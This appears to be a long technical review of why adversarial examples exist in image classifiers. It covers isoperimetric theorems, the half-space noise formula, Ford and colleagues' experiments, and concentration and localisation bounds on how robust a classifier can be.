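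The half-space formula also requires near-linearity to hold over the full length of the noise. The proofs cover only changes much shorter than the picture. The attack is that short, but Gaussian noise at a fixed σ has length σ√n, which is a fixed fraction of the picture's length however large n is. The theorems therefore support the formula for weak noise but don't establish it at the noise levels that Ford and colleagues use.

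### Random convolutional networks

All of these theorems assume fully connected layers, but image classifiers often use convolutional ones. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the results to convolutional networks with a proof that doesn't need near-linearity.

The proof treats the input as a set of positions, each with c values, or channels. Rotating the c values in the same way at every position doesn't change the statistics of a network whose first layer is random, so the original input can be treated as a randomly rotated copy of itself. If the units are odd functions (flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output), half of the rotated copies give a positive output and half a negative one. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations, similar to the Gaussian one, then implies that almost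 every copy is close to one whose output has the opposite sign. Only the first layer has to be random in this case. For ReLU networks, Daniely's proof requires all the layers to be random and their number to be fixed.

The change needed is at most about ‖x‖/√c, and less for inputs whose positions differ a lot from one another. But c is the number of channels, not the total number of values n, and a colour picture has only three channels, so the theorem gives no useful limit if the first layer uses small overlapping windows. The limit is more useful if the first layer cuts the picture into separate 16 by 16 patches, as many vision transformers do, because each patch then counts as one position with 768 channels. Even then, the limit that holds with 95% probability could be as large as 39% of ‖x‖, and a transformer's later layers don't fit the assumptions. The proof also gives no method for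 finding the attack.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the distance to about ‖x‖/√n, where n now counts all the input values, and showed that one gradient step finds the change. The proof returns to the earlier strategy of bounding the output, the gradient and the change in the gradient. The hard part is showing that no convolutional layer stretches any signal too much. Daniely and Mehalel do this by splitting the signal into frequencies, which a convolution handles separately, and bounding each small piece on its own.

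In exchange, they need a fixed depth, smooth units instead of ReLUs, and a number of channels that shrinks by at least a constant factor from each layer to the next. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Ordinary image networks usually start with three channels and add more in later layers, so they break both conditions on channels.

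### What training leaves untouched

Some theorems also cover trained networks, but only simple ones. Daniely cites two papers, by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, that prove adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks.

Melamed and colleagues assume that the training data lie in a flat subspace with s dimensions, where s is less than n. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. Those inputs have no component outside the subspace, so the part of the weights that points outside it keeps its random starting value. That part has no effect on the output for clean data, but an attacker can use it to change the output by moving an input out of the subspace.

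The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the starting weights have variance 1/n and the network adds up its N hidden units with fixed weights of ±1/√N. The slope of the output outside the subspace is then about

√(share of hidden units that are active × (n − s)/n)

With n = 3,072, s = 1,000 and half of the units active, the slope is 0.58, so a change of length about 5.2 moves a picture with a score of 3 to the boundary. If the pixel values have a typical size of 1, the picture's length is 55, and the change is about 9% of it. This is a neural-network version of Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, except that the tilt is left over from the random initial weights. As in their linear example, the problem doesn't show up in clean test accuracy, but Gaussian noise can reveal it if σ is large enough.

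Melamed and colleagues prove that penalizing large weights and starting with smaller weights can each make the network more robust to changes outside the subspace. The penalty steadily shrinks the unused part of the weights because fitting the data does nothing to counteract it, and smaller starting weights make that part smaller from the outset.

Vardi and colleagues assume that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, but not that they lie in a subspace. They show that gradient-based training can produce a network that is fooled by small changes to its inputs, even though a robust network that fits the same data exists. This vulnerability comes from the kind of solution that training tends to find, rather than from weights that training leaves unchanged.

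Neither set of assumptions describes a modern image classifier. Photographs share so much structure that they are far from perpendicular, and they vary at least slightly in almost every direction. Training also commonly uses a penalty on large weights, and often the optimiser Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately and so can change the part of the weights outside the subspace. A convolutional first layer processes small patches of the image. A 3 by 3 colour patch has only 27 values, and patches from real photographs vary in all 27 dimensions, so training changes every part of that layer's weights.

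A weaker version of the mechanism could still operate in directions where pictures vary very little, because training would correct the weights there only slowly. That would fit what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, that gradients on test pictures keep the √n growth of an untrained network. No theorem yet connects the mechanism to this growth for deep networks.

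## Do trained image classifiers follow the linear formula?

No theorem shows that the half-space formula holds for trained networks at realistic noise levels, so it has to be tested experimentally. Franceschi and colleagues extended their linear results to classifiers with nearly flat boundaries, and wrote in 2018 that state-of-the-art deep networks meet this condition. In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested the formula itself on five networks.

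Three of the networks classified CIFAR-10 images. Mądry and colleagues had published two of them, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training, and Ford and colleagues trained the third on images with added noise of up to σ = 0.4. The other two were Inception v3 ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and one trained on images with added noise of up to σ = 0.4. The test included no adversarially trained ImageNet network because nobody had yet released a robust one.

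### From the noise level to the nearest error

For each test picture, Ford and colleagues searched for the noise level σ at which the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. For a linear classifier with that error rate, the nearest error is at a distance of 2.33σ from the clean picture. They then ran a PGD attack from the clean picture and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. They grouped the test pictures in sets of 50 and plotted each group's median distance against its median σ, alongside the straight line the formula predicts.

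Most of the points were close to the line. Ford and colleagues concluded that it is not surprising that adversarial examples are so close to clean pictures, given how often these networks fail in noise. Noise training and adversarial training both increased σ and the distance, but noise training had the larger effect on σ and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

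Having more than two labels can explain some of this, because the nearest error can be farther away when the errors are split among several flat boundaries. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest error can be up to 3.06σ away with ten labels and up to 4.26σ away with ImageNet's 1,000. Points somewhat above the line can therefore occur even with flat boundaries. A boundary that bends around the picture would also raise the points, as would an attack that missed the nearest error.

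### How much can PGD prove?

The errors PGD finds are real, but it can miss closer ones, so the distance it reports is never shorter than the true distance to the nearest error. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that errors are roughly as close as the formula predicts, or closer. It is weaker evidence for Ford and colleagues' conclusion, which also requires that errors are not much closer than predicted, because a better attack might find much closer errors.

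*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared the distances found by a pool of seven attacks with the exact distance to the nearest error, using small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On average the attacks overestimated the distance by 2% to 5%. An overestimate of that size would hardly matter for Ford and colleagues' plots. But a pool of seven attacks should come closer to the exact distance than PGD alone, and the networks in the 2019 test were much larger, so the overestimates there could be larger too.

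The attack also had a size limit of 1, so the plots contain no distance above 1. On the predicted line, that distance corresponds to σ = 0.43. A picture that tolerates more noise than this appears below the line, even if its true distance fits the formula. The limit affects robust networks most, since they have the largest distances, and it may hide part of the adversarially trained network's departure from the line.

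Plotting medians also hides individual pictures. The error bars run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so they leave out half the pictures in each group. If one picture in ten had an error ten times closer than predicted, the median would barely move. That is acceptable for a claim about typical pictures, but an attacker who can choose which picture to attack would look for the ones with unusually close errors.

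### Starting from the noisy copies

Ford and colleagues also made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to an error. In one set of plots they held σ at 0.1 and compared pictures with different error rates. In another they held the error rate at 1% and varied σ.

The isoperimetric inequality implies that the true median cannot exceed −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the value for a half-space. The PGD estimates for all five networks were close to this limit. If these estimates are accurate, the networks were nearly as robust around noisy copies as any classifier with the same error rates in noise could be. An attack that found closer errors would move the estimates away from the limit.

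The measurements from noisy copies alone are weak evidence about the clean picture. If errors surrounded the picture only at a distance, as in the earlier example, the median for noisy copies would still be fairly near the limit (0.17 compared with 0.23), while the clean picture would be far from any error. The attacks that started from clean pictures rule out this shape, because they found errors at about the predicted distance. A half-space fits both sets of measurements.

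On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors farther from the noisy copies, and Ford and colleagues found that most of this gain came with a lower error rate in noise. The comparison helps explain this, because the network was already close to the limit and had little room to improve in any other way.

### Two-dimensional slices

Ford and colleagues drew flat slices through the space of pictures to see the shape of the boundary. Each slice was the plane through three points, usually the clean picture, a noisy copy that the network gets wrong, and an error found by PGD. Every point in the plane is itself a picture, so they ran the network on a grid of these points and coloured each one by the label the network gave it. In the typical slice, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge, and the PGD error is close to the clean picture.

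One ImageNet slice starts from a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the half-space formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, but a PGD attack aimed at the same label found one at 0.189. PGD can't underestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the formula's prediction was too large. If the boundary were flat and 0.189 away, the network would have labelled about 0.9% of the copies "miniature poodle", nine times the actual share. The boundary may curve away from the photograph, or the network may give other wrong labels to some of the copies beyond it.

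When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at a distance of 0.024, in an image the network labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur). That is a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle", but this isn't a fair test of the formula, because the prediction used only the noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle". If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would lie beyond it. Ford and colleagues don't report how many copies the network labelled "indri", so the formula may have failed badly here or not at all.

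The appendix has a CIFAR-10 example that suits the comparison better. At σ = 0.05 the network mislabelled about 1.7% of the noisy copies, which puts the nearest error at 0.106 for a single flat boundary and at up to 0.145 for nine of them. PGD found an error at 0.12. (The CIFAR-10 slice in the main text of the preprint has inconsistent numbers. It pairs an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 with a predicted distance of 0.081, but the formula gives 0.115. An error rate of 2.1% would fit, so the cause may be a misplaced decimal point.)

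For the picture in the appendix, Ford and colleagues also averaged many errors they had found with noise. A typical noisy copy is 2.77 from the clean picture, but the average of the errors was only 0.33 away, because most of the noise cancels in the averaging. The network still misclassified the average. If the errors fill a half-space, this must happen, because the average of any set of errors is also an error. If the errors had been in many small pockets scattered around the picture, their average would probably have been outside all of them.

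The choice of plane strongly affects how a slice looks. In a slice through the clean picture and two noisy errors, with no PGD error, the boundary doesn't seem to come near the clean picture. A flat boundary would look the same, because each noisy error points only slightly towards it. In a plane through two noisy errors, the nearest error would be about 1.7 away, compared with 0.106 in the best direction. Ford and colleagues also show a less tidy slice, where the PGD error and the noisy error have different wrong labels.

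A straight edge in a slice is weak evidence for the linear formula. If the boundary near the appendix picture were part of a sphere of radius 100, it would deviate from a flat surface by only 0.04 over the length of the noise, too little to see in a plot several units wide. Yet the error rate would fall from 1.7% to about 0.2%, or rise to about 9%, depending on which way the sphere curved. The slices support the claim that noise and attacks lead to errors in the same region, but the measured distances are a better test of how flat that region's boundary is.

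### Do ordinary mistakes occur in the same places?

Another slice passes through a clean test picture that the network wrongly labels "elephant" and an altered version of another picture that gets the same wrong label. Both errors lie in one connected region, though two points in such a region can still be very different kinds of mistake. Ford and colleagues take the connection as a sign that even ordinary test errors and adversarial examples belong together.

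Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared the two kinds of mistake on a task where a computer can work out every true label. Each image shows a random curve in 60 by 60 greyscale pixels, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of random numbers, the latent vector. They estimated how close an image was to the true border between the classes by gradually changing this vector until the true label changed.

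A standard network, ResNet-34, trained on 66 million of these pictures without repeating any, classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. The same network reached only 89% when trained on about 33,000 pictures.

The classifier's ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard pictures. About 53% of the pictures it got wrong were within the smallest distance from the true border that Kindermans and Staats tested, compared with 6% of all pictures. A person would also have trouble spotting the crossing in many of the misclassified pictures.

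Adversarial examples, by contrast, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. Kindermans and Staats made them with PGD, changing the pixels by an ℓ2 length of at most 0.15, which is very hard to see. The attack worked almost as well on easy pictures as on hard ones, so the network often missed crossings that were obvious to people.

They then restricted the attack to the data manifold, which here means the set of pictures the program can draw. The attacker could change only the latent vector, and the program recomputed the true label after each attack. In a separate test, they let the attacker change pixels but trained the network on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08.

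| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, ℓ2 limit 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Ordinary | Latent vector, most damaging size | 94.8% |
| With noise | Pixels, ℓ2 limit 0.15 | 92.84% |

Staying on the manifold and training on noise each removed more than 90% of the errors. Most of the remaining errors were on pictures near the true border, much like ordinary mistakes. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes for the latent attack and reported the most damaging one, so a tight size limit can't explain its weak results. Larger changes to the latent vector more often changed the true label as well, and sometimes made the picture easier to classify.

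This result counts against the idea that adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that lie nearby. It doesn't contradict the half-space formula, which starts from errors in noise. The program draws each curve from 100 points, so at most 200 numbers determine a picture with 3,600 pixels. Gaussian noise is spread equally over all 3,600 directions, so almost all of it moves the picture off the manifold, as the pixel attack does. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries likewise cause errors in noise but not on clean inputs. Kindermans and Staats didn't compare their attack distances with the formula, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it holds for these networks.

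They did find that noise training was a much better defence than it had been for Ford and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attribute the difference partly to their very large and perfectly labelled training set, and they doubt that the method would keep working on larger images. When they doubled the width and height to 120 by 120, clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, but an ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. A network trained on noise kept 96.5% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.15, better than at 60 by 60. At a limit of 0.30, which allows the same change per pixel as 0.15 does at 60 by 60, it kept 88.52%, worse than the smaller size at 0.15.

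### Later tests of linearity

Nobody appears to have repeated Ford and colleagues' distance measurements on models from 2025 or 2026. The five networks they measured were all convolutional, so it is unknown how well the formula fits current vision transformers.

The closest later work tests the linear approximation from the other side. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, predict the error rate in noise from the network's behaviour at the clean picture:

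1. For each wrong label, take the gap between the score of the predicted label and the score of the wrong one.
2. Divide this gap by the length of its gradient. If the network were linear, the result would be the distance to the boundary with that label.
3. Divide each distance by σ and work out how often Gaussian noise would cross at least one of the boundaries, without counting a copy twice if it crosses several.

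With only two labels, this is the half-space formula solved for μ. Han and colleagues compared the predictions with counts from 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, using networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. For a CIFAR-10 network, the predictions were accurate at low noise but got worse as σ grew. This is expected if the boundaries are nearly flat close to the picture but bend farther out.

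Averaging the score gaps and gradients over a few noisy copies improved the predictions, because the linear approximation then reflects the region that the noise reaches. Networks trained with a penalty on steep gradients followed the predictions up to higher noise levels. Training with noise has much the same effect as this penalty, so the linear formula may also be more reliable for networks trained with noise. This may not be true of adversarial training, which produced the largest departure from the line in Ford and colleagues' test.

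The method is also fast. For 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, counting errors took about 20 minutes on a graphics card, while predicting from the clean picture took 2 seconds and the averaged version took 6. But Han and colleagues didn't run attacks to check the distances in step 2. A network could match their predictions in noise and still have an error much closer than those distances, in a direction that can't be found from the gradient.

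## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

In 2018, four groups proved that, under certain conditions, every classifier has errors or class boundaries close to most of its inputs, however good its training was. Some readers took this to mean that adversarial examples are simply a fact about high-dimensional space. The proofs are sound, but each one assumes something about where the inputs lie. They share this argument:

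1. The inputs are concentrated, meaning that nearly all of them lie a short distance from any set that isn't very small.
2. The set an attacker wants to reach isn't very small. It may be the error set E, or everything the classifier gives a different label.
3. Nearly all inputs therefore lie a short distance from that set.

Ford and colleagues' argument about noise has the same form, with noisy copies of one picture in place of the inputs. Its first premise is certainly true, because the experimenter adds Gaussian noise. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so the premise needs evidence when the inputs are photographs. In the argument about inputs, the size of E is also the clean error rate, q, instead of the noise error rate, μ.

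### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a task in which every true label is known. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere the point is on. The attacker may only move a point along its own sphere, so the true label never changes. The paper uses the error-region definition, so an attack succeeds if it reaches E.

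If a classifier mislabels a share q of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n

This is the half-space formula with σ = 1/√n, the standard deviation of each coordinate of a random point on the sphere. Among error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the other points is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small patch around a pole, and the average point is about 1.4 from it along the surface. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and the average distance is 0.10.

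Gilmer and colleagues then trained networks at n = 500. One ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random points, but PGD found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If the errors formed a cap at the same average distance, the cap would contain about 3 in 100,000 points on the sphere. The network's error rate must be far lower than that, given its results on the 20 million points, so its errors were closer than the theorem requires. Across 60 other networks of three designs, the average distance was close to the theorem's limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure.

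High dimension didn't make errors unavoidable in this task. One of the designs squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. It makes no errors if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, every coefficient ended up in that range and there were no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. The effects of the faulty coefficients average out at a typical point, but an attacker can look for an error at a point where one of them dominates.

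Gilmer and colleagues set all the coefficients correctly and then continued ordinary training. The average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training optimizes the average loss, which errors this rare barely affect.

### Any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument needs nothing special about spheres. They describe a distribution by its concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of them. If α(b) falls quickly as b grows, the distribution is concentrated. The proof again uses the error-region definition:

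1. Suppose q is larger than α(b₁), but at most half of the inputs lie within b₁ of E.
2. The other inputs, S, then make up at least half of the total, so all but a share α(b₁) of the inputs lie within b₁ of S.
3. E is larger than that remaining share, so some point of E lies within b₁ of a point in S. But S contains only points farther than b₁ from E, which is a contradiction.
4. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b₁ of E. Applying the definition of α to this half shows that all but a share α(b₂) lie within b₁ + b₂ of E.

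This covers the sphere, the Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution on a cube. It also covers any distribution whose n values are independent of one another, when distance is the number of values changed (the Hamming distance). In that case, the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into errors by changing b values is at least

1 − exp(−b²/n)/q

For q = 1%, an attacker can cause errors on 99% of the inputs by changing about 85 of 784 values (11%), 170 of 3,072 (5.5%), or 1,200 of 150,528 (0.8%). Each change can be as large as the value's range allows, so the changes may be easy to see.

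The assumption of independence is a much bigger problem, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. A picture with independent pixels looks like television static. Mahloujifar and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether real images are concentrated.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues assumed that pictures come from a smooth generative model g, rather than assuming anything directly about pixels. The model's latent vector z consists of k independent standard normal values. In the simplest version of the smoothness condition, moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t.

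The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions applies to the latent vectors, and smoothness carries the result over to the pictures. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the pictures so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, about √k, and L is 1, then 2L is 20% of a picture's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The relevant dimension is k, the number of ways the pictures vary, not the number of pixels.

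This theorem uses the changed-prediction definition, so it holds for any way of dividing pictures among labels, including the correct way and the way a person would do it. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people's judgements withstand all small changes, then a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can't be a correct model of natural images.

They also compared the limit with real classifiers, using a generator with k = 100 that they trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the size of change needed to alter the classification of a quarter of the generated pictures, as a percentage of the pictures' average length.

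| | Changed picture must come from the generator | Any change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for every classifier | 10% | 10% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The adversarially trained network could be 50 times more robust to unrestricted attacks without contradicting the theorem. Some of this gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. But for changes to the latent vector, where the limit doesn't depend on smoothness, it was still more than four times the robustness this network achieved. Concentration in the latent space doesn't explain why the errors of these networks are so close.

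### Classes spread through the unit cube

Shafahi and colleagues worked with pixel values directly. A picture with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. They assume that the probability density of a class is never higher than some number U, and that the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. For a random picture from the class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a change of ℓ2 length at most ε makes it wrong, is then at least

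1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The theorem as printed has −2πε² in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out is a misprint. The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it too applies to perfect classifiers.

The proof stretches each coordinate of the cube to turn a uniform distribution into a Gaussian one, then applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. At least half of the cube has a label other than the class in question, so expanding that part by ε covers all but a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Images in the class that are safe from attack must lie in the remaining volume. Since the class's density is at most U, their probability is at most U times that volume.

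If U is 1, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of the pictures, whatever n is. Spread evenly, that change is about 4.6 steps per value on the 0–255 scale for a CIFAR-10 picture, and less than one step for a 224 by 224 photograph. The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. Even with U = 1 and a label that fills half of the cube, a limit of 8/255 only raises the guaranteed share from 50% to 53%. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets do expand about that slowly, so the weak guarantee isn't just the result of a loose proof.

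The strength of the bound then depends on U, which is 1 only if every possible picture is equally likely, which again means pure static. If each value in a class instead varies freely over half of its range, the pictures are still nothing like photographs, but U is now 2ⁿ. The bound then stays below zero until ε reaches about 0.47√n, a typical change of 0.47 to every value, which is enough to turn a mid-grey pixel almost black or white.

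The four theorems differ in what they assume about the inputs and in what counts as an attack:

| Where the inputs lie | Definition of an attack | Distance that reaches most inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on a sphere of radius 1 | Error region | About Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n |
| Any concentrated distribution, such as n independent values | Error region | For independent values, a multiple of √n of them |
| Pictures from a smooth generator | Changed prediction | About 2L |
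| In the unit cube, with density at most U | Corrupted instance | Large enough to make U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε) small |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to attackers who want one particular wrong label. If the target label covers a share V of the cube, the attacker needs an extra length of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π), apart from constant factors. This is about 1.5 for a label that covers a thousandth of the cube, and it doesn't grow with n. But the extended theorem also contains U, so it has the same weakness.

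### The test with enlarged digits

Only if U stays the same does the cube theorem imply that larger pictures are easier to attack, since the same ε is then a smaller change per pixel. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST digits by copying pixels, U grows just fast enough to cancel this effect, so the best achievable ℓ2 robustness doubles when the width and height do.

They trained classifiers on digits of several sizes to test this in practice. After ordinary training, the classifiers of larger digits were far easier to fool. After adversarial training, the curves of attack success against ε followed the theory, doubling in width each time the side of the digits doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. The extra vulnerability of large digits therefore came from ordinary training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much the same when they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures.

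Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class tasks with nearly the same n, MNIST digits at 56 by 56 (3,136 values) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube and so lowers U.

That explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure U, and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, most pixels in a digit are almost black or almost white, so a classifier can undo many small changes by rounding them to black or white. Still, the comparison shows that n alone is a poor guide to how robust a classifier can be.

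### Are real images concentrated?

Gilmer and colleagues first looked for a half-space that contains 1% of the MNIST digits but is far from the rest, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So an error rate of 1% on MNIST doesn't force the errors to be anywhere near that close.

Why can a set of errors be so far from most real pictures? Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give a clear answer for Gaussian data whose values vary together. In ℓ2, the error set that expands most slowly is a half-space across the direction in which the data vary most. If s is the standard deviation in that direction, expanding the set by ε raises its share from q to

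Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/s)

If all n values are independent with equal variance, s is the standard deviation of a single value and stays the same as n grows. If the values rise and fall together, s grows in proportion to √n. Suppose the average brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures varies with a standard deviation of 0.12. That is a spread of 6.7 in ℓ2, because brightness changes all 3,072 values. A classifier that was wrong only on the darkest 5% of pictures would then be open to attack on just 5.8% of pictures at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 it would be open to attack on 8.3%, even if the pictures were larger.

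Real data aren't Gaussian, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such error sets in real images. For ℓ∞ attacks, they clustered images from the densest parts of the training set, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then counted the test images in this error set before and after expanding it by the attack limit. The table compares the sets they found with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks.

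| Data and ℓ∞ limit | Error set, before expansion | Error set, after expansion | Network, clean error | Network, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network is almost as robust as the best error set in this search. On CIFAR-10, concentration accounts for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points. It may account for much less, since a better search could find a set that expands more slowly.

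Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the smallest expansion among such sets, measured on the images, converges to the true minimum for the distribution if the numbers of boxes and images grow together at suitable rates. But finding the set with the smallest expansion is hard, and their clustering method is not guaranteed to come close to it.

Prescott and colleagues found a much better set by searching only among half-spaces, whose expansion is easy to compute because the distance from any picture to a half-space has a simple formula. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their search raised the robust accuracy that concentration would still allow from about 82% (for a clean error rate of roughly 5%) to above 93%.

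According to Bunzel's 2026 figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, about 18 percentage points below 93%. The comparison is inexact because the model's clean error rate is 6.4%, and a larger error set would lower the 93% a little. Some of the model's remaining failures may also be on pictures that no longer show their original class, but a correction of almost six points, like Bartoldson and colleagues', would still leave most of the gap.

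However, the 93% estimate is for an error set, and a network could match it only by confining its mistakes to one side of a flat boundary and getting everything else right, including every picture within the attack limit. Real classifiers tend to fail on pictures that are hard to label. Zhang and Evans made this objection to the earlier estimates in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021). They found that the error sets of leading models contain pictures with much less certain labels than random sets do, and restricted the search to account for this. The restriction can only lower the estimate of what is achievable, but it makes the estimate a more realistic target.

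### What a robust classifier needs from the data

The estimates above start from an error rate and ask how far the errors can be from other pictures. Pal and colleagues (2023) asked instead what the data must look like for any robust classifier to exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise their answer in terms of localised distributions. A class is localised with exponent a if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−an). (Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing, because the impossibility theorems need concentration of a quite different kind.)

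They prove that a classifier can be robust only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of it lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension, at a rate that depends on the size of the attack. For example, suppose a classifier gives a label only to inputs in a ball of radius 1, and an attacker can move an input by 0.1. Only inputs within 0.9 of the centre are safe. That inner ball has 73% of the volume in three dimensions, but about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of it in 3,072 dimensions, and a robustly classified class has to fit almost entirely inside it.

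Localisation alone isn't enough, since two classes could be in tiny regions that touch. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the regions of different classes are well separated, and prove that the two conditions together are sufficient. If the regions are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest region withstands every change of length up to ε.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) estimated how localised real classes are. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and images from 10 AI image generators, each shrunk to several sizes. For every class they fitted a box around all the images, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies, and computed

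λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n

This is an estimate of the exponent a. The table gives the average over the classes in each collection.

| Images | 32 by 32 | 48 by 48 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated images | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

An exponent of 0.80 means that the sides of the box have a geometric mean length of 0.45, and an exponent of 2.91 means 0.05, compared with 1 for the sides of the cube. A class's share of the cube therefore shrinks faster than exponentially as the pictures get larger. One would expect this if many of the added pixels nearly repeat their neighbours, because the difference between two neighbours then varies very little.

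At the larger size, most of this localisation comes from what all photographs of seeds have in common rather than from the classes. For all the seed photographs together, the exponent rises from 0.43 at 32 by 32 to 2.31 at 96 by 96. Measured against the box for the whole collection, a typical class has an exponent of only 0.37 at 32 by 32 and 0.60 at 96 by 96.

These exponents leave the cube theorem with nothing to say about such pictures. If a class fits in a box of volume e^(−λn), its density must reach at least e^(λn) somewhere, so U is at least that large. Write γ for the mean squared error of the attack, which makes ε² equal to nγ. The guaranteed probability of an adversarial example is then at best

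1 − exp(n(λ − πγ))/(2π√(nγ))

This bound can be above zero only if πγ is at least about as large as λ. At γ = 10⁻⁴, a typical error for an attack, πγ is 0.0003 and λ is at least 0.80. For seed photographs at 32 by 32, the theorem's lower bound on the probability is therefore 1 minus a number with more than a thousand digits, so it guarantees nothing. At 96 by 96, that number has about 35,000 digits. The bound becomes positive only when γ reaches about 0.25 at 32 by 32, or 0.93 at 96 by 96. An attacker would then have to change each value by about 0.5 or 0.96 of its full range, which would wreck the picture.

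The estimates of λ have a serious weakness, which is that they rely mostly on altered copies of photographs. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96 by 96 colour picture has 27,648 values. Most classes in the original collections have only a few hundred images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The seed classes, for example, have 300 photographs each, with 100 altered versions of every one. We can't tell from these copies how much new photographs of the same seeds would vary, and the true boxes may be considerably larger.

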